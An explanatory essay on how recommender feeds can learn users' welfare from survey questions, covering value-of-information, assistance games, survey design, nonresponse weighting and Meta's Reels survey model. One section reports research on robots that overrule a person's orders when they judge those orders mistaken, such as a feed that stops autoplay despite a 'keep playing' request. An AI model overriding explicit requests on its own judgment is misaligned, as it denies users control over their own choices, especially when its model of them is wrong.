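value = s × [φ(u) − u × (1 − Φ(u))] = 0.2236 × [0.03275 − 2.236 × 0.01267] ≈ 0.001

If answering reduces her welfare by 0.05, a tenth of the expected benefit of an evening, the question is worth asking only if the system uses the answer for about fifty evenings. That is possible because habits last, though her circumstances may change within two months. A platform can also train a model on some users' survey answers to predict other users' answers. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, told the podcast TalkRL that training recommenders on people's judgements of well-being would depend partly on needing little enough human feedback to be affordable.

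Several questions together can be worth far more than the sum of their separate values. Three answers would be worth about 0.009 per evening, nine times as much as one, because a single answer can rarely overturn this default, while three often could if the default is wrong. The loss from asking all three would be 0.15, which the gain would offset in seventeen evenings. A system that judged each question separately might never ask the first one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the related point that a question of little value in itself may be worth asking because the answer makes a useful follow-up possible. With the shared error from the earlier example, though, even unlimited answers would be worth only 0.001 per evening, the same as one answer without that error.

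The value of asking also depends on how close the decision is. If the prior mean were +0.1 instead of +0.5, one answer would be worth about 0.048 per evening, nearly fifty times as much, and its benefit would outweigh the burden of asking on the second evening. In both cases, the answer would reduce the variance of the system's estimate from 0.25 to 0.20. Designers often choose questions by expected information gain, meaning how much they expect the answer to reduce uncertainty. Jeon and colleagues suggest using it to decide which kind of feedback to request, and note that one can subtract the burden on the user. But information gain alone would rate these two questions equally, even though one is worth 0.048 per evening and the other 0.001.

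In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that decides whether to ask a question by estimating how much the answer would help it do the task. The assistant, built on a large language model, keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants and simulates how the user would answer under each one. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

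In a test of household planning, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. General-purpose reasoning models asked for less clarification when the researchers had them reason for longer. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results support the method of choosing questions but don't show how interruptions affect real people.

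Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct the assistant after it had acted. When corrections took little effort, asking first often had no benefit, because acting and waiting for a complaint was just as informative. A feed could similarly play the next video and treat a press of "stop" as the answer. This works well for someone who presses "stop" whenever she has had enough. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, however, the impulsive self keeps users watching after they want to stop. The system would then mistake the lack of a correction for approval, and a question the next morning could be worth asking.

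### Systems that are unsure what people want

So far the system has treated the user as a source of evidence, but she may also know that it is learning from her. A theory of AI assistance developed since the mid-2010s allows for this. A retrospective, *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, describes the naive plan that preceded the theory, which was to infer human values from a huge record of human behaviour and then train an AI to pursue them. In response to problems with that plan, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a game between a human and a robot, of a kind that others now call assistance games.

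Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows those preferences, but the robot starts with only a prior over them. The robot does better by learning what she wants, but it shouldn't adopt her desires as its own. If it sees her wanting coffee in the morning, it shouldn't start wanting coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally if all it keeps from her past behaviour is its current probabilities for her preferences. A recommender's estimate of a user's welfare would have to include the system's uncertainty to serve the same purpose, because a single number such as 0.2 doesn't show whether another question is worth asking.

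In one example, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. The robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was ignoring it would learn only that she prefers staples. Starting from a prior that treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

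Users of recommender systems teach them in similar ways. Someone might skip a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want a week of similar ones, or play an album to an empty room so that the service recommends more like it. A system that assumes she is only consuming will misinterpret both choices. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an approach in which the human picks actions partly for what they convey, and the robot interprets them accordingly. This works only if each side has a roughly correct idea of what the other is doing, but few users know how their feed interprets a skipped video.

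Assistance games also differ from the usual way of learning a reward, in which designers first collect feedback and fit a model of what people want, and only then have the system maximise the model's score. A platform that ran a survey every March and fixed its weights until the next one would be doing this. In an assistance game, the system can keep learning while it acts, so it can wait to ask about late-night viewing until it has a late-night decision to make. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits the approach to Fern, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and their co-authors, and presents it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chat assistants on people's judgements of the assistants' replies.

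The main practical obstacle has been computation. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier experiments used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient algorithms for assistance games in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly.

The theory's assumptions are a bigger problem for a commercial feed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a game in which the human sends messages and the receiver, unlike in other signalling games, aims to maximise the sender's utility. A platform that earns money from viewing time has a different aim, so it could estimate her welfare perfectly and still keep her up past midnight.

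People may also not know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a robot helping someone who learns what is good for her only by trying things. It points out that inferring preferences from choices can fail when people are still discovering their preferences. A new user may click on gardening videos to find out whether she likes them, and her early answers may be guesses.

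A platform also serves many people at once. If their answers set a common default, someone who mildly dislikes political posts has a reason to report hating them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explores how far people will mislead a robot when they have to do so through their own choices and are worse off if they choose what they don't want. Surveys lack this safeguard because an exaggerated answer is as easy to give as an honest one.

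### When to depart from what someone asks

A system that treats requests as evidence will sometimes do something other than what the user requested. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when this helps. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then does whatever the estimate favours.

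If the person always orders what is best for her, the two robots should do the same thing. If she makes mistakes, the second robot does at least as well on average in every round, provided that its model of her is correct. Her mistakes partly cancel out over many orders, so the robot can learn her preferences more accurately than any single order expresses them. For example, if she has told the app on twenty evenings to stop at eleven, but taps "keep playing" at five past eleven on the twenty-first, a system with a correct model of her lapses might do well to stop anyway.

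A more error-prone person eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn from her orders because they are worse evidence.

The result changes when the model is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered to the person obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that simply followed orders. Simplifying a model can therefore make the system more likely to overrule people, even though a simple model may look more modest.

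A feed could go wrong in this way if its designers assumed that each minute of viewing is worth the same amount to a user, positive or negative. Suppose a user can stop now, watch for half an hour or watch for an hour, and she asks for half an hour. If minutes are good for her, an hour is best, and if they are bad, stopping now is best. No value per minute makes half an hour better than both alternatives, so the system would have to treat her request as a mistake and give her either an hour or nothing. Her request is reasonable, but the model can't represent a user who enjoys the first half hour and then has had enough.

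Milli and colleagues propose a way to check whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, without using a prior, and checks whether acting on those preferences would mean obeying the order. If the model is adequate, it nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, the model has probably left something out, and the robot should keep obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, a robot that made this check did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and no worse when the model was complete.

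The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Its argument rests on proofs and on simulated people whose mistakes follow a simple mathematical pattern, and it acknowledges that real people's mistakes don't. For a feed, erring towards obedience seems right mainly because mistakes are easy to undo. If the system plays fewer videos at a user's request and she misses them, she can ask for them back.

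### A possibility the prior leaves out

A prior can also make an override impossible. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of b by the probability of the answers given that value, so a value with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever users say.

Suppose the designers assume that people don't watch things that harm them. Their system allows for only two values of b, +0.5 and 0, which it treats as equally likely at first. The true value is −1, and the woman's answers average −1 with only random error. After ten answers, the system assigns a 99.8% probability to the evenings making no difference to her. Its estimate stays slightly above zero, so autoplay keeps running. More answers would only raise the probability it assigns to this wrong value.

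A narrow prior is less of a problem. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the answers did eventually produce an override, though it took 51 of them. Milli and colleagues note that the robot's estimate will converge on the truth if the prior gives the truth some probability. On a continuous scale, every exact value has a probability of zero, so the condition becomes that the prior gives some probability to every small interval around the truth, as a normal prior does. The system also needs a correct model of how answers go wrong, and enough information to separate the errors from the benefit. In the shared-error example, the estimate stopped at 0.2 even though the prior allowed for a b of −1.

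Designers seldom set a probability to zero on purpose. They are more likely to leave a possibility out, as when a value formula rewards viewing time but has no term for regret. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues warn that a robot can infer the wrong goal if its list of candidate goals is wrong or if people don't behave as its model assumes. They propose that the robot instead try to increase what the person is able to do. In their example, a robot opens two doors that lead to different places instead of guessing where the person wants to go. The nearest equivalent in a feed might be a prominent stop button and an easy way to change the subject, which the platform could offer without knowing whether the nightly hour is good for her.

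Designers can still learn from the answers that the model is missing a possibility, even if the answers can't correct the system's estimate. If the evenings made no difference, ten answers would average −1 or lower in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. Bayes' rule only compares the listed values with one another, so it won't show that all of them fit badly. Someone has to compare the answers with the model's predictions, and then add the possibility that the evenings harm her.

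## What should users be asked, when, and who answers?

The woman who watches videos for an hour each night could truthfully tell her app that the videos match her interests, that each one satisfied her, that she will be back tomorrow, and that she regrets the evening. A system that asked about only one of these could conclude that the hour was good or bad for her, depending on which it chose. Applying Bayes' rule to her answer would not show that the system had asked the wrong question.

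### What each question measures

Users can be asked several questions about their experience, and each requires a different judgement. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three survey questions on a large social media platform: "To what extent does this video match your interests?", "Was this video worth your time?", and how likely users were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this". Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). Researchers who study phone use also ask about regret.

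| Subject of the question | What she has to judge | Closest account of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Interest match | Whether the video fits her tastes | Preference |
| Satisfaction | How good the video was | Experience, or preference |
| Time well spent | Whether it beat other uses of the time | Reflective endorsement, if she stops to think |
| Intention to return | What she will do later | Preference, if she returns by choice |
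| Regret | Whether she should have done something else | Reflective endorsement |

Interest match is the furthest from welfare. Someone who follows true crime may wish she hadn't seen a video that matches her interests exactly. Satisfaction is closer, but it concerns a single video, and much of the harm in Kleinberg and colleagues' model comes from the length of the session. The woman could be satisfied with all eight videos and still wish she had stopped at five.

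Regret does reflect what else people could have been doing. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, through 1,445 social media sessions in one week. Session length predicted regret (coefficient of 0.36), but the gap between how long participants had meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted it about twice as strongly (0.76). In a model with both, the coefficient for length halved to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after people had been using productivity apps, when they presumably had something better to do.

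Participants estimated the gap between their planned and actual use themselves, so the regret it predicts may also have biased their estimates. Someone who regrets an hour of scrolling may misremember having planned only ten minutes. Asking users "How long do you want to stay?" when they open the app would avoid this bias and also give the platform the number of videos they want, which Kleinberg and colleagues' model requires.

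Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several participants had found significant differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" The second question isn't about the user's welfare. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose it because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. A platform could also do this to defend a feed it didn't want to change.

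### A question that predicts return

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta named their question about returning "Retentive Relevance". They reasoned that satisfaction surveys measure how people felt about a video they had already watched, while the people who run a platform want to know what users will do next, and that stated intentions often predict behaviour well.

They first interviewed eight Americans about how they understood the question, and seven could consistently tell it apart from the other two questions. Then, in December 2024 and January 2025, they asked users in 18 countries the three questions separately and collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. The survey appeared at random right after a video, including videos that people had skipped.

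Psychometricians check that a new measure agrees with related ones, but not so closely that it is redundant. Bakhshi and colleagues found that users' average answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with their answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with those about interest match. Intention to return was closer to time well spent (0.69) than to interest match (0.55) for motivational, educational and DIY videos, but closer to interest match (0.65, compared with 0.51) for videos about celebrities, technology or fashion. An answer of "very likely" may therefore mean that one video was useful and that another was about a favourite singer. Likes, viewing time and other engagement signals provided little information about the answers.

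The main test was whether a user's answer about one video helped predict whether they would return the next day. The baseline model had 28 days of each user's behaviour, that day's activity, and details of the user and the video. In the table, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen user who returned above one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Evidence available to the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
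|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With time well spent | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. For users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted probability of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

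For a live test, the researchers trained a model to predict the answer for videos that a user hadn't rated, and used its predictions to move videos up or down the feed. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, which is about three extra sessions in every 10,000. Likes rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. The largest changes were in complaints: "not interested" taps fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. (The paper describes these figures both as percentages and as percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so a percentage is the more natural reading.)

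None of this shows that the question measures benefit. A smoker who wants to quit can accurately predict that he will buy another packet tomorrow. The woman can answer "very likely" on a night she regrets. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, she keeps opening the app until her utility falls to zero. A platform that ranks videos by intention to return would count her answer in the videos' favor.

Bakhshi and colleagues count the poor predictions from the other two questions in favour of their own, which makes sense only if the aim is to predict return. For someone interested in welfare, it is more striking that knowing whether a user found a video worth her time did nothing to help predict whether she would return. One video is a tiny part of anyone's week, so this doesn't show that benefit and return are unrelated over months. But it suggests that a platform can't use next-day return to check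 whether a question about welfare is working.

The fall in complaints is better evidence that users benefited, because complaining takes effort and people seldom do it by accident. But a feed with fewer unwelcome videos can still keep people up just as late. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a two-week experiment don't establish that users benefit in the longer run.

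Kuaishou's researchers validated their question in a similar way. Users who tapped "dissatisfied" also engaged less than usual with the video, and those who tapped "satisfied" engaged more. Li and colleagues treat this agreement as support for the survey. Some agreement is reassuring, but a survey whose answers always matched behaviour would be no use for correcting conclusions drawn from behaviour. A harder test would compare short questions by how well they predict what the same people say in a long conversation a month later.

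### Now, tomorrow or once a month

Kuaishou's question appears while the video is still playing, once the user has watched seven seconds or half of it. Li and colleagues justify it with the theory of experienced utility, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used for how good or bad an experience feels as it happens. He contrasted it with remembered utility, or how good or bad the experience seems afterwards.

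People remember an experience differently from how it felt at the time because memory gives little weight to its length and a lot to its most intense moment and its end. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and his colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute in one trial. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for an extra half-minute while the water was slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain.

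Suppose the woman's enjoyment of her hour, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 6 for the first fifty minutes and 2 for the last ten. Her average is 5.3. If her memory averages the best moment and the last one, she will remember the hour as a 4. If the app had stopped her after fifty minutes, she would remember it as a 6, despite having missed ten mildly pleasant minutes. On the experience account, stopping her would have been an improvement only if her enjoyment of whatever she did next was above 2, which we can't learn from her rating the next day.

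But a question during the video comes too early for other purposes. She doesn't yet know how tired she will be in the morning, or whether she will ever cook the recipe. By the next day she knows more about the consequences but remembers less of the experience. After several days she may have forgotten most of the forty clips, so a delayed question suits a film, an article or a whole evening better than a thirty-second video. Reflective endorsement needs some delay, but people can forget an experience over that time without reflecting on it.

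People's regrets also change with time. Ahmed and colleagues note that psychologists have found that people at first mostly regret what they did, while regret about what they failed to do builds up over the long run. The woman might tell the app tomorrow that she regrets the scrolling, but in ten years she might regret not ringing her friends, which no question about a video would bring up.

Platforms also survey whole sessions. Some platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop ask about the last session at the start of the next one, when the user has had some time to feel the effects. This misses everyone who didn't come back, including people who left because the last session was so bad. Questions about life in general cover more, but ranking changes rarely affect the answers enough to measure, typically moving broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations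 over one to six months. One platform's staff concluded that "a narrow scope works".

Forethought's design, from January 2026, gathers evidence at several points so that each can make up for what the others miss. The system observes what a user is drawn to in the moment, and a few days later it asks which items turned out to be worthwhile. It also tracks which items led to others she valued and which led to things that "felt empty", and it tries to learn when she would rather have napped or gone for a walk. Occasional interviews give her time to think, and the system uses them to learn how the evidence that is easier to collect relates to her considered views.

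In terms of the earlier calculation, the interviews reduce the error that all the quick answers share. They can be rare because they are used to calibrate a model that predicts her endorsement from data the system already has. Forethought presents this as a rough sketch and reports no trial. It also notes that a good system needs a lot of data about people's long-term preferences, but people may not supply it until the system is good.

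The sketch also lets users steer in plain words, with requests that no set of buttons could anticipate, such as "I need something light but not mindless". Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop hoped that language models would make such requests practical. But they doubted that people would write whole sentences, since on most platforms at most a few percent of users use the existing controls. An interviewer can do some of that work for them. In the feed experiment described earlier, interviews improved on the baseline more clearly than wishes people had specified by hand.

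A conversation also makes a tap easier to interpret. If the woman says she isn't glad about the hour, a language model can ask whether she means the videos, the time of night or the day she has had. But it can also lead her toward an answer, for example by asking "Was it too long?" instead of the more open "What would you change?", so an automated interviewer needs the same testing as any other questionnaire.

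### Flattering answers and uneven scales

People sometimes give answers that make them look good, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. A man who wants to be someone who watches documentaries may give a dull one four stars, even if only a computer will see the rating. Because many people err in the same direction, collecting more answers won't remove the bias.

One remedy is to ask users how other people would react. Participants in the platform workshop often got different results when they asked users whether a post would anger other people rather than whether it made them angry themselves. People may admit more readily to a reaction if they can attribute it to others. For welfare, though, this loses much of the value of asking, because the woman has good evidence about whether she is glad of her own evening but can only guess about other people's.

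Rating scales cause other problems. Workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. One YouTube survey therefore used the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This spreads out the favourable answers but gives unhappy users only one option.

People also use the same scale differently. Suppose one user rates four videos 5, 5, 5 and 4, and another rates them 3, 3, 3 and 2. The second user may have the same opinion of the videos but rate more harshly, or may be getting less out of the app. Subtracting each person's average rating removes the difference in either case. That works well for choosing between videos for one person, but a platform that wants to know which users are having a bad experience needs another way to compare people, such as asking about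 concrete effects like lost sleep.

### The people who don't answer

Most people ignore surveys. Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on it less than 2% of the time, so it gets less than one click per 10,000 views. Users rarely complain unprompted either. Over 95% of Kuaishou's users report fewer than 1% of the videos they watch, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025).

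Users may not answer a survey even when its designers care about the answers. POPROX, an academic news service whose builders include Michael Ekstrand, sends its readers a short weekly survey that rotates through its topics over five weeks, with one question per topic. Many readers only skim the newsletter's headlines, so their clicks are a poor measure of whether they liked it. But Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) report very low engagement with the survey in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, and are considering whether to offer an incentive.

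A low response rate makes estimates imprecise, which a large platform can overcome by asking more people. Nonresponse bias is harder to fix. Suppose 10,000 people see the question "Are you glad you spent the last hour here?" Half use the app daily, and 3,000 of those 5,000 are glad. The other half use it occasionally, and 1,000 of them are glad, so the true share of glad users is 40%.

If 3% of the daily users answer, the platform gets 150 answers, of which 90 are "yes". If 1% of the occasional users answer, it gets another 50, of which 10 are "yes". Half of the answers are "yes", and that share would be the same with ten million users instead of ten thousand.

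The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting. The platform estimates how likely each person was to answer and weights their answer by one divided by that probability. A daily user's answer then counts for 33⅓ people and an occasional user's for 100. The "yes" answers add up to 90 × 33⅓ + 10 × 100 = 4,000 out of 10,000, which is correct.

Now suppose that being glad itself makes people more likely to answer. In both groups, 3% of those who are glad respond, compared with 1% of the rest. The platform receives 120 "yes" answers and 60 "no" answers. It can weight the answers to correct for the groups' different response rates, 2.2% for daily users and 1.4% for occasional users, but that barely helps.

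| Who is more likely to answer | "Yes" before weighting | "Yes" after weighting | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| People who are glad | 67% | 62% | 40% |

Weighting works in the first case because the platform's records contain every factor that links answering with being glad. In the second case, the records are missing at least one such factor, and the platform couldn't tell this from the 180 answers.

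Google's researchers faced both kinds of bias. Users of one of its recommenders answered roughly 2% of surveys, and Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that response rates rose with satisfaction. They built a neural network with two outputs that share a learned representation of the user, the item and the situation. One output predicts how satisfied the user would say she was, and the other predicts whether she would answer at all. When training the first output, they weighted each real answer by the inverse of the predicted probability that the user would answer.

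Two adjustments made this workable. Non-answers outnumbered answers by about fifty to one, so the researchers trained the second output on equal numbers of each and rescaled its probabilities to match the true response rate. They also capped the weights. Without a cap, someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering would count as a thousand people, and a handful of such answers could dominate the model. The cap makes the estimates steadier but leaves some of the bias.

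The new model predicted satisfaction more accurately for people who were unlikely to answer, and no less accurately for the others. When Google used it to rank recommendations in a live experiment, dissatisfying experiences fell overall. They fell most among the users who answered least, but rose slightly among those who answered most. The accuracy test could only compare predictions with answers Google had received, so it couldn't directly check predictions for people who never respond. For them, the method relies on the assumption that held in the first case above and failed in the second.

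A survey of American federal employees illustrates how that assumption can fail. Poststratification, a related correction, reweights respondents to match the known make-up of the population, assuming that similar people who didn't respond are equally satisfied. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) instead tracked the proportion of dissatisfied answers on each day of a six-week response period. Contrary to the poststratified results, the trend suggested that satisfaction strongly affected who took part. If the proportion keeps changing as slower people reply, an analyst can extrapolate the trend to those who never reply. A platform could try this with an emailed survey, but not with a prompt that disappears at the next swipe.

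Nonresponse can also distort a comparison between two feeds, even when the platform assigns users to them at random. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated an experiment in which both groups were equally satisfied, but 15% of one group responded and 9% of the other. Because responding also depended on satisfaction, the first group appeared more satisfied by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A platform could mistake such a gap for an improvement, or create one deliberately by choosing whom to ask.

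What people write or say to a system offers some evidence about the experience of those who leave no rating. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had a language model estimate customers' satisfaction from 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm. Customers had rated about 6% of the conversations. The estimates averaged 3.62 out of 5 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for all of them, so the ratings alone would have made the service look considerably better than it was.

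The authors' firm, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with customers' own ratings and differed from them by at least two points in 83 of 385 conversations, so the model was far from a perfect substitute for asking. The method suits chat assistants better than video feeds, because people mostly watch feeds in silence. A video platform could instead offer to pay a small random sample of the people who ignored its question to answer it. Some would ignore the offer too, but the answers from the rest would give the platform a first measurement of a group it otherwise has to guess about.

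## How do users' answers enter a recommender's objective?

The woman who watches for an hour each night has already seen a clip when she says it wasn't worth her time, and the recommender is unlikely to show it to her again. Her answer can improve her feed, or anyone else's, only if the platform uses it to predict how people would answer the same question about videos they haven't seen.

### From one answer to a prediction

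Suppose the platform picks one of her viewings at random, a house-renovation clip that ends on a cliffhanger, and asks "Was this video worth your time?" She chooses "barely", the second-lowest of five options. The platform gives her answer extra weight to make up for similar people who ignored the question.

Platforms often reduce such an answer to a yes or a no. At Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues counted the top two options as yes and the bottom two as no. They left out the middle option because including it made their model worse at telling the two groups apart. At Google, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues counted the middle option as dissatisfied (*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, 2021).

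Her "barely" is a no under either rule, and it becomes one training example for a survey prediction model. In a simple version, the model computes the probability of a yes like this:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)))

Each x describes the user or the video, and each a is a coefficient that the model learns. Many of the x's can be predictions that the recommender already makes. Suppose the recommender predicted a 90% chance that she would finish the renovation clip and a 1% chance that she would share it, and the model turned these into a 70% chance of a yes. Her no counts as zero, so the model's prediction was 0.7 too high. Training lowers each coefficient in proportion to the error times the input, which is 0.63 for finishing and 0.007 for sharing. One answer changes the coefficients very little, but if thousands of people finish cliffhanger clips and then say they weren't worth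 the time, the model learns that a high chance of finishing is poor evidence of a yes.

The platform can then run the model on every candidate video for every user, including new uploads and users who have never seen a survey. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues were already using item-level surveys. One said its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Several platforms had also found that the same model worked better on some kinds of content than on others, with differences between cat videos and politics, for example, so they might need extra surveys where it did badly.

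A correlation of 0.2 is low, but no model could reach 1, because answers vary by chance. In the earlier example, where users' benefit had a standard deviation of 0.5 and their answers had a random error of 1, even the true benefit would correlate only 0.45 with the answers. A weak prediction also becomes more useful when there are more videos to choose from. If predictions and answers are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, the video with the best prediction out of 100 will on average get an answer half a standard deviation above the mean.

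### What the weight decides

The platform now has to combine the predicted answer with the other terms in its value formula. In the first example, where each expected second of viewing earned one point, video A scored 50.4 and video B scored 31. Suppose the survey prediction model gives A a 40% chance of a yes and B an 80% chance.

| Weight on the predicted answer | Video A | Video B | Ranked first |
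|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4 | 31.0 | A |
| 20 | 58.4 | 47.0 | A |
| 48.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | Tie |
| 60 | 74.4 | 79.0 | B |

Choosing the weight means deciding how many seconds of viewing a guaranteed yes is worth, and the order reverses when that number passes 48.5.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the survey term can't add more points than its weight. If the weight is less than the 19.4-point gap between A and B, B would still rank below A even if A were certain to get a no and B a yes. A platform with such a weight could truthfully say that users' answers affect its ranking, even though they would only change the order of videos that were already close on engagement.

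The weight also has to be larger when the prediction model is less accurate. Suppose 60% of all answers are yes and the model is calibrated, so that 70% of the videos it gives a 70% chance of a yes do get one. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, their standard deviation is about 0.1, so about two-thirds of them lie between 50% and 70%. If the model gives A 50% and B 70%, their order reverses only when the weight reaches 97.

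A calibrated model's predictions already stay close to the average when it has little information, much as the earlier Bayesian estimate stayed close to the prior after a single answer. Giving the model a small weight because it is imprecise would therefore discount the answers twice. The weight should reflect how much a yes matters compared with a second of viewing. Designers have reason to reduce it further only for errors that calibration against the collected answers can't reveal, such as a badly worded question or a bias in who responds.

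Bakhshi and colleagues instead left most scores unchanged. Their system adds a fixed bonus when the predicted probability of a yes is above 0.76. When the probability is below 0.38, the system subtracts a penalty that grows as the probability falls. In the example, A at 40% would keep its score and B at 80% would get the bonus, so B would overtake A only if the bonus exceeded 19.4 points. They publish the thresholds but describe the sizes of the bonus and the penalty only as adjustable, so outsiders can't tell how large a gap in engagement an answer could overcome.

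A platform can also use the predictions mainly to rank bad videos lower. *USM* (2024) trains a model on answers to in-feed surveys and adds the model's predictions to the ranking to limit negative experiences. It argues that recommenders tend to give more weight to positive signals because negative ones are scarce.

### Facebook Reels

In January 2026, Meta published an engineering post about a system of this kind for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day, Facebook selects some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It weights the thousands of daily answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, and converts each one to yes or no.

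A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a large recommender from scratch, so Meta trained a small model, which it calls the User True Interest Survey model, on top of the main ranking model. The small model's inputs are the main model's predictions and new features that describe the video and the user's behaviour and interests. Using those predictions lets it draw on what the main model has learned from far more plentiful behavioural data.

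With this design, the small model can learn only about disappointment that correlates with its inputs. For example, it can learn that a long predicted viewing time with few predicted likes often means a poor match. But if two videos have the same predicted behaviour and the same features, the model will predict the same answer for both, even if people are glad to have watched one and regret watching the other.

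Meta uses the survey model's predictions in both the final ranking and retrieval, the first rough search for candidates. In the final ranking, they are an extra input to the value formula, so a high prediction gives a video a "modest boost" and a low one moves it down. In retrieval, Meta uses the survey data to rebuild its profile of each user's interests and find more candidates that fit, and trains some of its retrieval models to imitate the survey model's predictions.

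Retrieval matters because a value formula can only reorder the videos that retrieval selects. If retrieval selects them by predicted viewing time, a slow video about clock repair may never become a candidate for the one user who would have given it a 5, however much weight the formula gives her answer. Meta says the new system shows people more high-quality niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

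Meta tested how well the model and the company's earlier rule of thumb identified videos that users would say matched their interests. Precision, the share of videos predicted to match that did match, rose from 48.3% with the rule of thumb to 63.2% with the model. Recall, the share of matching videos that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

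Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test matched users' interests. The approximate results for every 1,000 videos would be:

| Outcome | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to match, and did | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted to match, but didn't | 191 | 151 |
| Matched, but the system missed it | 215 | 133 |
| Correctly predicted not to match | 416 | 456 |

The old rule was slightly less accurate than predicting that no video would ever match, which would have been right about 61% of the time. So part of the improvement came from replacing a weak rule, and the new model still gets more than a quarter of its predictions wrong.

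Some press coverage overstated the gain. Social Media Today reported that alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, which compares the old precision with the new accuracy. Precision rose by about 15 points and accuracy by about 12.

In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and content that broke Facebook's rules fell by 0.34%. If the change in high ratings is relative, and about 39% of videos matched before, the share of videos that matched would have risen to about 41%. This increase is much smaller than the gain in precision might suggest, because the survey prediction is only one part of the ranking.

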